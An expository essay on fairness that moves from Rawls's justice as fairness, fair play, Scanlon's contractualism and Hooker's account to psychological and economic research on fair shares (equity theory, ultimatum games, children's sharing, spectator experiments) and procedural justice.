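The name "justice as fairness" comes from this setting. Rawls means that just principles are the ones people would agree to in a fair situation. He doesn't mean that justice and fairness are the same concept, any more than "poetry as metaphor" would mean that poetry and metaphor are.

Rawls thinks they would reject the principle of maximising total benefit, because nobody would have a reason to accept a lasting loss so that others could gain more. They would choose two other principles. The first gives everyone the same full set of basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are both attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and of most benefit to the worst-off members of society.

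The argument depends on a distinction between the rational and the reasonable. People are rational when they choose effective means to their own ends, and reasonable when they are willing to propose fair terms and keep to them, provided others do the same. Rawls later observed that we can call an offer perfectly rational, given someone's strong bargaining position, and still call it outrageous. For example, it may be rational for a landlord to double the rent because his tenant has a new baby and can't move, but it isn't reasonable. This sense of "reasonable" is close to the one in the dictionary definition of fairness.

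Rawls (1985), in *Justice as Fairness*, defines fair terms of cooperation as terms that each participant may reasonably accept if everyone else does. The people behind the veil of ignorance choose rationally, but only under conditions we set because they are reasonable. Rawls also says he was mistaken to have earlier described the theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice.

Dworkin asked why an agreement that nobody made should matter to anyone. Rawls agrees that hypothetical agreements don't bind people, but he uses the original position to work out what we already believe. For instance, we think that being rich is no reason to expect others to accept principles that favour the rich, and the veil reflects this by hiding who is rich. This is a good reply, but it means that the veil can't convince somebody who rejects those beliefs.

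Rawls's theory doesn't cover exams. He designed it for the basic institutions of a democratic society and left open whether it extends further. But we can borrow his method and ask which deadline students would choose before any of them knew who would fall ill. An exception for hospital stays would require little of each student, perhaps a medical certificate, and would protect them all from a zero they could do nothing to avoid. They might also like an exception for oversleeping, but the deadline would then have little effect.

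### Fair play

Rawls also has a principle for individuals, which is closer to what people mean by playing fair. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated it in 1955. When people carry on a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their freedom, those who have kept the rules have a right that others who benefit keep them too. The version McPherson quotes from Rawls in *Fairness as a Dummy Concept* applies only if the institution is just and the person has voluntarily accepted its benefits or taken advantage of its opportunities.

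The principle explains what is wrong with riding a tram without paying. One missing fare makes no noticeable difference to the tram company or the other passengers, but the fare dodger enjoys a service that exists because other people pay.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a story about a neighbourhood of 365 adults, including you, that has a public address system. Some of your neighbours draw up a list that assigns each adult one day to play records, read the news and tell amusing stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen and enjoyed it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no obligation to give up your day, because people can't oblige you to do something in return by giving you benefits you never asked for.

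Rawls's condition that people accept the benefits voluntarily answers much of this. Hearing a neighbour's jokes is not the same as accepting them on the understanding that you will tell some yourself, although the case is less clear if you open the window. But with this condition, the principle may not explain why people should contribute to clean air or national defence, which they receive whether they accept them or not. Nozick concluded that the principle can't replace people's actual consent. That seems too strong, since the fare dodger chose to get on the tram and owes a fare even if he never promised to pay one.

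The students in our case chose to enrol, and they benefit from grades that mean something partly because others hand in their work on time. That is a reason not to excuse the student who overslept, and a stronger reason not to excuse one who forges a medical certificate. But it doesn't settle what to do about the student with appendicitis, because fair play requires people to do their part under fair rules, and a rule without exceptions may not be fair.

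### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon answers this kind of question without a veil. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposes that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. The people in this imagined agreement may know who they are. Each wants principles that the others, who share this aim, couldn't reasonably reject either, and this keeps them from simply favouring themselves.

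To apply the test, we ask how a principle would burden the people in each position, and compare the most serious complaint against it with the complaints against the alternatives. We may not add up different people's complaints. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room, where he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The station should rescue him at once, however many millions are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

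Under a rule with no exceptions, the student with appendicitis fails an exam because of something she couldn't control. Under a rule that gives sick students back the time they lost, an examiner has to read one script a few days late, and the other students run a slight risk that somebody will cheat. The sick student's complaint is much stronger than theirs, so she can reasonably reject the rule with no exceptions. If she asked for five extra weeks instead of the two days she lost, her classmates would have the stronger complaint. By this standard too, the oversleeper has a weak case, since he could have avoided his zero by setting an alarm.

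Critics have said that the test is circular. If a rejection is reasonable only when the principle is unfair, we need to know what is unfair before we start. Scanlon does count unfairness among the grounds for rejecting a principle, for example when it arbitrarily favours some people over others with the same claims. But this doesn't defeat the test, because many of the complaints it compares are about other things, such as pain or a failed exam. The test is better described as organising our judgements than as replacing them, since two people could apply it carefully to a student with a migraine and disagree.

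### Whether "fair" just means "right"

Scanlon's test is meant for wrongness in general, not specifically for unfairness. The test works well as an account of reasonable treatment, which may be a problem for defining fairness as right or reasonable treatment. On that definition, perhaps "fair" just means "morally right".

Hooker acknowledges that people often use "fair" in a broad sense, in which a fair decision takes proper account of every moral reason that applies. What is fair then depends on which reasons are strongest. If you would benefit more than I would from some medicine, and nothing else matters, it is fair that you get it. If the medicine is mine because my mother gave it to me, and ownership outweighs the difference in benefit, it is fair that I keep it. The answer may change again if you need the medicine because I carelessly injured you.

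Hooker thinks this usage is unfortunate, because we already have "morally right", "morally justified" and other terms for the final verdict. The broad sense also rules out some things we want to say. Suppose a criminal credibly threatens to burn down a school unless a teacher keeps her innocent pupils in for an hour. She should keep them in even though it isn't fair on them, and she might well tell them both things. In the broad sense of "fair", she would be contradicting herself. Some wrongs also aren't unfair to anyone, such as torturing a stray cat when nobody is around (though some people might say this is unfair to the cat).

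Hooker's own account is narrower. He makes fairness depend only on certain moral reasons: desert, agreements, needs, and strict prohibitions such as the one on taking people's organs without their consent. He would prefer to replace needs with priority for the worse off, because he doubts that there is a principled line between needs and mere wants. An action's total benefit is not one of these reasons, so fairness can conflict with doing the most good.

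Horse racing shows how agreements can affect what is fair. Organisers sometimes make the best horse carry extra weight, which is unfair if the race is purely a test of the horses' ability. But if all the owners have agreed to it, Hooker thinks it is fair to the owners. He suspects that many people who still dislike the practice see the horses, which haven't agreed to it, as the contestants.

To keep fairness separate from benefit, Hooker must also reject Broome's view that unfair treatment in itself harms the person who suffers it. If it did, any calculation of benefits and harms would already include fairness. Hooker asks you to choose, for purely selfish reasons, between two similar lives, one of which has slightly more pleasure, friendship and achievement but also one small unfairness. He thinks you would clearly be better off with that life. The example is persuasive about small unfairnesses,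 but someone could accept it and still think that the unfairness is a small harm, which the extra goods outweigh.

McPherson thinks Hooker's list is still too broad to give "fair" a meaning of its own. In McPherson's view, fairness means that people get what they are due, and we have to use our other moral beliefs to work out what that is. We judge slavery to be unfair because we already know that it is unjust, not the other way around. Similarly, whether affirmative action is unfair depends on which kinds of different treatment count as discrimination, which we can't determine from the meaning of "fair".

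This resembles Westen's argument that equality is empty, and it is right about where our standards come from. But it doesn't make "fair" mean "right", because what a person is due is only part of what matters morally. When the criminal threatens the school, the pupils aren't due a detention, but the teacher should give them one anyway. So a fair decision can be one that treats people reasonably given what they have done, what they need and what others have promised them, even when something else matters more.

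The limits of this narrower sense are hard to define exactly. Hooker says that a doctor who takes your liver against your will has treated you unfairly, which is true but sounds like an understatement, as it did for the stolen computer. He also thinks people often appeal to fairness but seldom agree about it because the reasons behind it are so varied. Philosophers dispute what desert and need are, and agreements are often vague. Two examiners may both want to give a student what she is due but disagree about whether a migraine entitles her to an extra day.

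## How people judge fair shares

Most people divide food, land and wages without a theory of claims. Psychologists and economists try to work out which rules people follow. They measure perceived fairness, which is how fair people judge something to be, by asking people or watching their choices.

### Equity theory

In papers of 1963 and 1965, the psychologist J. Stacy Adams proposed that workers judge their pay by comparing two ratios. A worker divides what she gets from the job, such as pay and status, by what she puts in, such as hours, effort and experience. She does the same for someone she compares herself with, and feels fairly treated if the results match:

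her outcomes ÷ her inputs = the other person's outcomes ÷ the other person's inputs

Aristotle gave the same proportion as a standard of justice. Adams used it to predict how people feel and what they do next.

Suppose Priya earns £800 for 40 hours' work, and Tom earns £750 for 30 hours of the same work. Priya earns more in total, but she gets £20 an hour and Tom gets £25. Adams expected someone in her position to feel distress and try to reduce it. She could ask for £1,000 or work only 32 hours for her £800, either of which would bring her to £25 an hour. Failing that, she might persuade herself that Tom's experience makes his hours worth more, compare herself with somebody else, or leave. The theory is hard to refute because it allows so many responses, and even doing nothing might mean that Priya has changed her mind about Tom.

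Adams also predicted, more surprisingly, that Tom would be uncomfortable. He and William Rosenbaum hired students to conduct interviews and told some of them that they weren't qualified for the hourly rate they would get. Those students completed more interviews per hour than students who thought they were qualified, as if to earn the extra money. Later psychologists pointed out that people who have just been told they are unqualified may work hard to prove otherwise, whether or not they feel overpaid. Outside the laboratory, well-paid people can also always decide that they deserve their pay.

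### Equity, equality and need

The American psychologist Morton Deutsch argued in 1975 that Adams's equity rule is only one of the rules people use, and that their choice depends on what they are trying to achieve together. They reward people in proportion to their contributions when they mainly want productivity, share equally when they mainly want good relations, and share according to need when they mainly want to look after people's welfare.

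A family that runs a restaurant might use all three rules in a day. The parents pay their grown-up children by the hours they work in the kitchen, give everyone the same dinner, and spend the evening with the child who is ill. Deutsch's theory explains why they can use different rules without changing their minds about fairness.

The theory is less helpful when a group has several aims, as most workplaces do. A manager who wants people to produce more also needs them to help each other. *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, a review by Fehr and Wu (2026), describes an experiment in which unequal pay among comparable workers greatly reduced effort and cooperation. Paying by contribution might therefore reduce productivity if workers can't see what each person contributed. People may also disagree about the group's main aim. A fast worker is likely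 to think it is production, while a slow one may put more weight on a friendly atmosphere.

### The ultimatum game

Saying you value fairness costs nothing, so economists prefer to study choices that cost people money. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced in 1982, a proposer offers to split a sum with a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

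Few people play like this. Students in industrialised countries typically offer 40% to 50%, and responders reject offers below 20% about half the time. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. They reported in 2001 that mean offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) notes that behaviour differed substantially from pure selfishness in all 15 societies. People were more generous in societies where they traded more in markets and gained more from cooperating, but their individual characteristics didn't predict how they played.

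This seems to fit the two extremes. Lamalera's whale hunters go out in large crews and have to divide the catch, whereas a Machiguenga family gets most of its food by itself. But a selfish proposer who fears refusal will also make a generous offer, so such offers don't prove a concern for fairness. Refusals are more puzzling, since the responder gives up money and gets nothing for it.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt offered an explanation in 1999. They assumed that people value money but dislike unequal outcomes. With two players, the value of an outcome to player *i* is

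*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − αᵢ × max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − βᵢ × max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

Here *x*ᵢ is the player's own money and *x*ⱼ is the other player's. The weight α, often called envy, measures how much the player minds having less than the other. The weight β, often called guilt, measures how much she minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is never larger than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

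Suppose two players are dividing 10 and the responder's envy weight is 1. An offer of 3 leaves the proposer with 7, so the offer is worth 3 − (7 − 3) = −1 to the responder. She refuses it, because refusing leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0. An offer of 4 is worth 4 − (6 − 4) = 2, so she accepts it. At an offer of 3⅓, accepting and refusing are equally good for her. If her envy weight were ½, that point would be 2.5, and she would accept the offer of 3.

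Guilt explains why some people share even when the recipient cannot refuse. Keeping all 10 is worth 10 − 10β to a player, where β is the strength of her guilt about having more, and an even split is worth 5. She therefore splits the money evenly if β is more than ½. The formula does not easily explain why some people give away 2 or 3 out of 10. Each unit she gives lowers her payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so if the first unit is worth giving, she should keep giving until the shares are equal.

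### Whether refusing a low offer is fairness or envy

In the ultimatum game, a responder who turns down 3 out of 10 gives up her own share to make the two players equal, since both then get nothing. Broome would count this result as perfectly fair, but an observer might suspect she just couldn't stand the other player getting 7.

*It's not fair* (Shaw and Choshen-Hillel, 2017) tested whether people see objections to unequal pay as concern for fairness. In the study, 103 Americans read about the Knobies, an alien species who do jobs like ours and claim to care about fairness. In one version, Knobies get upset only when they earn less than someone else for the same work. In the other, they get upset only when they earn more. Participants rated the statement that Knobies really care about fairness on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. The average was 3.48 in the first version and 5.32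 in the second. The pattern was the same with Knobies who would give up $2 to stop someone else from getting $8, a choice participants attributed to envy.

This is awkward for economists, because their standard test of a concern for fairness is whether people refuse low offers. By ordinary standards, the guilt weight in Fehr and Schmidt's formula is much better evidence of fairness than the envy weight. But the participants knew that the Knobies were happy to be overpaid, and we don't usually know this about a person who refuses 3 out of 10, who might also have refused 7 out of 10. She may also have been punishing the proposer for a mean offer, which is closer to Wierzbicka's protest about a broken rule than to envy or a dislike of inequality.

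### How children share

Shaw and Choshen-Hillel report that children aged 3 or 4 already object to getting a smaller share than others and will make sacrifices to avoid it, but they don't reliably make sacrifices to avoid a larger share until about 7 or 8. In a 2008 study of 229 Swiss children by Ernst Fehr, Helen Bernhard and Bettina Rockenbach, each child chose between keeping two sweets and giving one of them to another child. About 9% of those aged 3 to 4 shared with a child from their own group, compared with 45% of those aged 7 to 8.

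Some younger children even want more than others. Mark Sheskin, Paul Bloom and Karen Wynn found in 2014 that children of 5 and 6 would give up part of their own reward to make sure another child got less than they did. A child of this age who shouts "it's not fair" may therefore want a larger share than other children rather than an equal one.

Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson avoided this problem in 2012 by giving the children nothing to gain. The children heard about two boys, Dan and Mark, who had done the same work and were to be rewarded with five erasers between them. Children aged 6 to 8 overwhelmingly said that the experimenter should throw the fifth eraser away rather than give one boy more. Bloom points out in Evonomics that they said so even when the boy with fewer would never find out, so they can't have been trying to spare his feelings. They weren't envious either, and a child who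 just wanted to be kind would have given the eraser to one of the boys.

But the children were comfortable giving Dan three erasers and Mark two when Shaw and Olson told them that Dan had done more work. They were using something like Adams's equity rule, which seemed to require throwing the extra eraser away when the work was equal.

Older children rely on merit more. In a study by Almås and colleagues of Norwegians aged 10 to 18, most fifth-graders favoured equal shares, but from the seventh grade onwards most accepted differences that reflected people's performance. Participants didn't become more or less selfish with age, so their idea of a fair share seems to have changed independently of how much they cared about fairness. Since children of 6 can already reward extra work, the change is probably in when they think merit should count. The study couldn't separate the effects of growing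 up from those of being graded at school for years. Early experience does have some effect. An American experiment randomly assigned children of 3 and 4 to preschool, a parenting programme or neither, and more than two years later those who went to preschool were more egalitarian than the control group.

### Whether people mind inequality or only unfairness

*Why people prefer unequal societies* (Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom, 2017) uses findings like these to argue that people are bothered by economic unfairness rather than economic inequality. In most laboratory studies, nobody has done anything to earn a larger share, so an equal division is also the fair one, and we can't tell whether people want equality or fairness. When the two conflict, as they do once Dan has worked harder, people choose fairness. People also choose a society in which some are richer than others when asked to describe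 an ideal one.

The evidence about ideal societies comes from a 2011 survey of over 5,000 Americans by Michael Norton and Dan Ariely. On average, respondents wanted the richest fifth of the population to have about a third of the wealth, when it actually had about 84%. Although this ideal is unequal, one reader commenting on Crooked Timber's *The poverty of psychology* (2017) objected that Norton and Ariely don't seem to claim that people prefer unequal societies. Their other results strengthen the objection, because 49% of respondents chose a completely equal distribution over a moderately unequal one that resembled Sweden's. Since so many people chose complete equality when it was offered, the unequal average is weak evidence that people prefer unequal societies.

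As with the labourers in the vineyard, whether a split is equal depends on what we count. If Dan gets three erasers and Mark gets two, they may still be getting the same number per hour of work, so someone who prefers that split may still want a kind of equality. Starmans and colleagues are right that people don't want everyone to have the same income whatever they do, but this doesn't show that equality is unimportant to them.

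A better test would be to look for people who want equal shares even when they know one person has done more. Economists have done this in 60 countries.

### Experiments with impartial spectators

In spectator experiments, workers do a task for money, and then a spectator decides whether to redistribute what they earned. The spectator has no stake in the result, so her choice should reveal what she thinks is fair. When James Konow tried this with undergraduates in Los Angeles in 2000, they mostly divided the money in proportion to what each worker had done.

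Economists now usually distinguish three views of fair shares. Suppose Ann makes six baskets and Ben makes two. By luck, Ann's buyer pays £5 a basket and Ben's pays £25, so Ann earns £30 and Ben earns £50, a total of £80.

| View | What counts as fair | Ann's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Half each | £40 | £40 |
| Meritocratic | In proportion to baskets made | £60 | £20 |
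| Libertarian | What each of them earned, luck included | £30 | £50 |

The meritocratic share is Adams's equity rule. It also has the same form as Sharadin's formula for dividing grain, with baskets in place of the strength of people's claims.

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden compared Americans with Norwegians in identical situations and found that the Americans accepted significantly more inequality. The United States had many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians, but the share of meritocrats was similar in both countries. Almås and colleagues later stressed that Americans did not accept more inequality because they cared more about merit.

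*Fairness Across the World* is much larger. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues released it as a working paper in 2025, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in September 2026. In 2018, Gallup recruited over 65,000 spectators, with representative samples of at least 1,000 people in each of 60 countries that together contain about 80% of the world's population. Each spectator made one real decision about a pair of online workers, according to an early presentation of the study (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020). One worker had $6, adjusted for local prices, and the other had nothing. The spectator could leave the money alone, change the split to $4.50 and $1.50, or give them $3 each.

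Spectators were randomly assigned to one of three versions. In the luck version, a lottery had decided which worker received the $6. In the merit version, the more productive worker had received it. The cost version also used a lottery, but half of any money the spectator moved was lost, so equal shares meant only $2 each. The economists measured the remaining inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for two people is the difference between their incomes divided by the total. It is 1 if one worker has everything, 0.5 after the partial transfer and 0 if both have the same amount.

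*The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026) reports that the average inequality people accepted was 0.366 in the luck version and 0.678 in the merit version, so merit increased it by 85%. *Merit or luck?* (Mercer, 2026) reports that losing half the money in the transfer increased accepted inequality by only 14%. This is striking because economists have often treated the cost of redistribution as the main reason to accept inequality.

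### Which countries accept which inequalities

Worldwide, the study classed 37% of people as meritocrats, 37% as libertarians and 27% as egalitarians (the figures are rounded). Meritocrats were most common in Canada (70%), Australia (68%) and Italy (65%), and libertarians in China (71%), Vietnam (64%) and Uganda (63%). Views on luck differed most between countries. Norwegians accepted the least inequality from a lottery, and Chinese people the most.

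Since each spectator made only one choice, Almås and colleagues could not tell whether a particular person was a meritocrat. They instead estimated the share of each type. Egalitarians are the share who equalised the money in the merit version, and libertarians are the share who accepted inequality in the luck version. The share of meritocrats is the share who accepted inequality from merit minus the share who accepted it from luck. This method works if the groups are alike, which random assignment should ensure, and if hardly anyone would accept inequality from luck but reject it from merit.

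The labels may still mislead, because a spectator who leaves the money where it is might think the lottery was fair or might not want to interfere with strangers' pay. *Non-meritocrats or choice-reluctant meritocrats?* (Belguise, Huang and Mo, 2024) tests this with students at elite universities in China and France. The Chinese students more often left the split as they found it, even when it was already relatively equal. Among the students who changed the split, the Chinese distinguished merit from luck and redistributed as much as the French. If this is also true of the general population, many of China's "libertarians" are people who would rather not choose. Another difficulty, according to Bertil Tungodden, one of the economists behind the 60-country study, is that some cultures have no concept of luck because they believe everything that happens has a meaning (*Which inequalities do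 people think are okay?*, Science Norway).

Even so, the difference between China and Norway also appeared in a follow-up study in which adults decided how to reward pairs of children. Those in China accepted almost as much luck-based inequality between five-year-olds as between adults, while those in Norway accepted practically none between five-year-olds.

These results only partly support Starmans and colleagues. Most people accepted inequality when one worker had done better, but about a quarter of the world's population seems to want equal shares anyway. These people may not dislike inequality as such. They may think fairness requires equal shares, in which case inequality and unfairness are the same thing to them. Some may even be applying Adams's proportional rule strictly. If the better worker did 10% more, a proportional division of $6 would be about $3.14 and $2.86, and the spectators'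 nearest option was $3 each. The libertarians cause a different problem. They left a worker with nothing because of a lottery, so if they care about fairness, their idea of it doesn't depend on who deserves what.

### What people count as merit

People can care more about who won than about how much work each competitor did. Björn Bartling and four colleagues asked over 7,000 Americans to divide earnings between the winner and runner-up of a competition. NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions* reports that about a third let the winner keep everything, and that winners received about two-thirds of the money on average. People accepted more inequality when it came from performance than from luck, even when the winner won by the smallest possible margin. Adams's ratio can't explain this, because the two competitors' inputs were almost the same.

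People also tend to ignore why someone worked less. Andre (2021) asked Americans how much money workers deserved when some had faced conditions that discouraged effort. The participants paid for effort at the same rate whatever the conditions had been. Some thought this was the right way to reward people. Others understood that the conditions had affected effort but didn't correct for it, because they couldn't know how hard the disadvantaged workers would otherwise have worked.

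*A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour* (Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which most meritocrats moved strongly towards equal shares when they couldn't tell merit from luck. Splitting the money evenly avoids the risk of giving it all to the wrong person. So an equal division doesn't always come from a belief in equality. For example, a manager may give the whole team the same bonus because they don't know who did the work.

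People also often don't fit neatly into one of the three views. In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) found that most respondents took positions between strict egalitarianism and strict libertarianism. Hypothetical questions and choices with real money gave nearly identical results, which suggests that asking people about fairness is more reliable than economists tend to assume.

In politics, people who share a view of fairness can still disagree about the facts. Two meritocrats will judge the same rich man differently if one thinks he worked for his money and the other thinks he inherited it. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, studied the United States and five European countries and found that beliefs about merit predicted support for taxes and transfers strongly among meritocrats but less well among everyone else. This makes sense, because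 an egalitarian would redistribute the money whether the man earned it or inherited it.

### What researchers still don't know

Fehr and Wu regard it as largely settled that people care about fairness and will pay for it. Even in anonymous, one-time experiments, where nobody can gain a reputation, many people share money, refuse unfair offers and punish those who take advantage of others. Purely selfish people appear to be a minority.

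Researchers often can't tell what people regard as fair in a given situation. Workers who object to unequal bonuses may want equal pay, doubt that the firm measured their performance accurately, or remember a promise that it broke. Researchers also need to know whom the workers are comparing themselves with and what they think of the procedure for setting bonuses. When someone supports rewards for merit as a spectator but not when her own money is involved, researchers don't know whether she has switched to a different idea of fairness or kept the same one and chosen the money.

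Most of these experiments also involve only two people, whereas a tax system affects millions. Fehr and Schmidt's formula for larger groups averages the gaps between a person and everyone else, using one weight for all those who have more than she does and another for all those who have less. People don't seem to weigh the gaps this uniformly. When participants in experiments could redistribute income across many ranks, they paid most attention to the very poor, the very rich and those just above or below themselves.

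## How people judge fair procedures

A worker who gets a small bonus can complain about the amount or about how her manager chose it. The first complaint is about distributive fairness, the fairness of who gets what. The second is about procedural fairness, the fairness of how someone makes a decision.

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people accept bad outcomes more readily when they think the process was fair. In *An integrative framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed results from 45 samples and found that procedures affected people's reactions most when the outcome was bad. For example, a worker who gets the bonus she hoped for is less likely to ask how her manager chose it.

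### Thibaut and Walker's trials

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker started this research with mock trials, described in their 1975 book *Procedural Justice*. They compared two kinds of trial. In an adversary trial, as in American courts, each side has a lawyer who gathers evidence and argues its case. In an inquisitorial trial, as in much of continental Europe, the court investigates the facts itself. In both, the judge has decision control (control over the verdict), but an adversary trial gives the two sides much more process control (control over presenting the evidence).

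*Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* describes a later experiment of this kind. Researchers led 111 male students to believe they had been charged with wrongdoing, although each knew he was innocent. The researchers tried each student under an adversary or a nonadversary procedure, then told him he had been found innocent or guilty. Some students rated the trial before hearing the verdict and others afterwards, because a verdict can affect how people rate the trial.

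Thibaut and Walker found that defendants were more satisfied with the verdict after an adversary trial, whether they won or lost. Their participants were Americans, but familiarity with adversary courts probably doesn't fully explain the result. *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution* asked 178 people in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany to rate four types of procedure. They generally preferred those that gave the disputants more control, and not only in countries with adversary courts. Having a lawyer on their side can't fully explain the defendants' satisfaction either, because observers with nothing at stake also preferred adversary trials. Latour (1978) set out to explain this pattern in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*.

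### Leventhal's six rules

People might want more from a procedure than process control. In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules by which people judge whether a procedure is fair. A panel choosing someone for promotion could break any of them.

| Rule | What it requires | How the panel could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Treating people alike, and not changing the procedure from one time to the next | It interviews one candidate for an hour and another for ten minutes |
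| Bias suppression | Keeping out favouritism and self-interest | The chair's nephew is a candidate |
| Accuracy | Basing decisions on good information | It credits a candidate's sales to somebody else |
| Correctability | Having a way to put mistakes right | It refuses to look at the sales figures again |
| Representativeness | Taking account of the concerns of everyone affected | It ignores the night shift, whom the new manager will supervise |
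| Ethicality | Respecting general moral standards | It reads the candidates' private messages |

Consistency is the only rule that concerns equal treatment. *Procedural Justice* (1996), an article on business regulation, takes it to mean treating different businesses alike and compares it to reliability in science. An inspector whose thermometer reads two degrees too high is consistent, but will wrongly fail every restaurant whose fridge is only just cold enough.

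Bias suppression often makes treatment more equal, as when it stops the chair from favouring her nephew. But it isn't simply a second rule of equal treatment, because it also rules out bias that affects everyone equally, such as that of a judge who earns a fee for every conviction. The other four rules don't require comparing people. For example, the panel has a candidate's sales figures right if they match what she sold, regardless of what other candidates sold.

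In *What Is Procedural Justice?*, the psychologist Tyler notes that four earlier studies found consistency to be the most important of the six rules. He got a different result from interviews with 652 people in Chicago about their recent dealings with the police or courts. He estimated how much each aspect of the procedure contributed to their fairness ratings when the others stayed the same. The authorities' effort to be fair had the largest weight (0.30), followed by their honesty (0.23) and ethicality (0.21). People's chance to have a say and the quality of the decisions each had a weight of 0.17. Consistency had a weight of only 0.04, which was not statistically significant.

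This may be partly because people seldom know how the police treat others. Only a third of Tyler's interviewees knew of a friend, relative or neighbour who had dealt with the authorities in the past year, whereas colleagues can compare how they are treated. Consistency also mattered more to people who had received a bad outcome, perhaps because they had more reason to wonder whether others had done better. The weight for effort is less informative than it looks, since asking whether a police officer tried to be fair is almost the same as asking whether he was fair.

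### Why people want to speak

Psychologists call the chance to state one's case "voice" and have two main explanations for why people value it. Thibaut and Walker's instrumental explanation is that people want to speak because it helps them get a good or fair result. E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a relational explanation in their 1988 book, *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*. They argued that people value being heard because it shows that those in authority respect them and regard them as full members of the group.

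Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested these explanations in 1990. If people value speaking only because it can influence a decision, they should see no value in it once the decision is final. The psychologists gave 179 students a task with a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some could give it only after the target was final, and the rest could not give an opinion at all. The psychologists also gave some students in each group useful information about the task, which made the procedure seem fairer.

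Students gave the highest fairness ratings when they had spoken before the decision, but those who spoke afterwards still gave higher ratings than those who had no say. Some of them may have hoped that the experimenter would relent, which would be an instrumental reason to value speaking late. The psychologists therefore also measured how much control the students felt they had. This explained some but not all of the effect of voice, so both explanations seem to be partly right.

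*Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) reports two studies in which people assessed their own written work. Researchers had first promised them different amounts of influence over its evaluation, assigned at random. The more people appreciated having a say, the fairer they thought the process was. This supports the relational explanation, although people who already felt well treated may have been more inclined to appreciate having a say.

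The two explanations may also apply at different times. Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) acknowledge that studies support each one. They argue that people choose a procedure based on what they expect to get from it, but judge it afterwards largely by how they were treated. In the laboratory studies in *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000), people's motivation to voice a grievance varied with the characteristics of the authority hearing it.

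### How people are spoken to

In 1986 Robert Bies and Joseph Moag argued that people judge how a decision-maker treats them separately from the formal procedure. Interactional fairness is the fairness of how people are spoken to and informed during a decision. For example, people value a chance to speak less if the manager looks at her phone while they talk. Bies and Moag used the example of recruitment, where candidates expect recruiters to tell the truth, treat them with respect, avoid improper questions and give reasons for decisions. A firm could score every application accurately and allow appeals, but still be unfair in this sense if the interviewer joked about a candidate's accent.

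Jerald Greenberg found in 1990 that how managers explain a pay cut can affect what employees do as well as how they feel. A manufacturer temporarily cut pay by 15% at two factories. At one, managers explained the reasons at length and said they were sorry, while at the other they said very little. Employee theft rose at both factories, but more where managers had explained little. Because there was only one factory of each kind, other differences between them may have contributed to the gap.

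The best-known questionnaire on all these kinds of fairness is a 20-question scale that Jason Colquitt published in 2001. It has four parts.

| Part | Number of questions | A typical question, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | 4 | Does your outcome reflect the effort you put in? |
| Procedural | 7 | Could you express your views during the procedure? |
| Interpersonal | 4 | Did the person in charge treat you with respect? |
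| Informational | 5 | Did that person explain the procedure thoroughly? |

The interpersonal and informational parts divide interactional fairness in two. To test whether this division was justified, Colquitt gave the questions to 301 students, who answered about their grades, and to 337 employees of a car-parts manufacturer. Colquitt used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks statistically whether answers group together as a theory predicts. If people didn't distinguish respect from explanation, those who rated their boss highly on one would nearly always do so on the other, and a three-part scale would fit the answers about as well as the four-part scale. The four-part scale fitted best in both groups.

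*A step toward a common measure of organizational justice* (Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet, 2014) tested the scale in the public sector and also found the four parts, but with signs that voice might be a separate factor. Tyler's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* uses just two dimensions, fair decision making (voice and neutrality) and fair interpersonal treatment (respect and trust). Researchers have since applied similar categories to decisions by algorithms. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies on such decisions.

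Colquitt's tests show that people answer the four groups of questions differently, but they don't show that the questions cover everything people mean by fairness. The distributive questions all follow the equity rule, so a worker who thinks the firm should have shared its bonuses equally, or according to need, has no good way to say so. The rest of the scale hardly covers equal treatment either, except in the procedural questions about consistency and bias.

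### How much depends on winning

Whether people call a procedure fair seems to depend only partly on whether they won. In Tyler's Chicago interviews, people with better outcomes tended to rate procedures as fairer, but the average correlation was only 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Many people evidently thought a procedure was fair even though they lost, or unfair even though they won.

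Tyler concluded that favourable results have little effect beyond that of how fair people thought their experience was. Ratings of how favourable people's outcomes and treatment had been explained 33% of the variation in their satisfaction with outcomes. Ratings of fairness explained 60%, and the two sets of ratings together also explained 60%.

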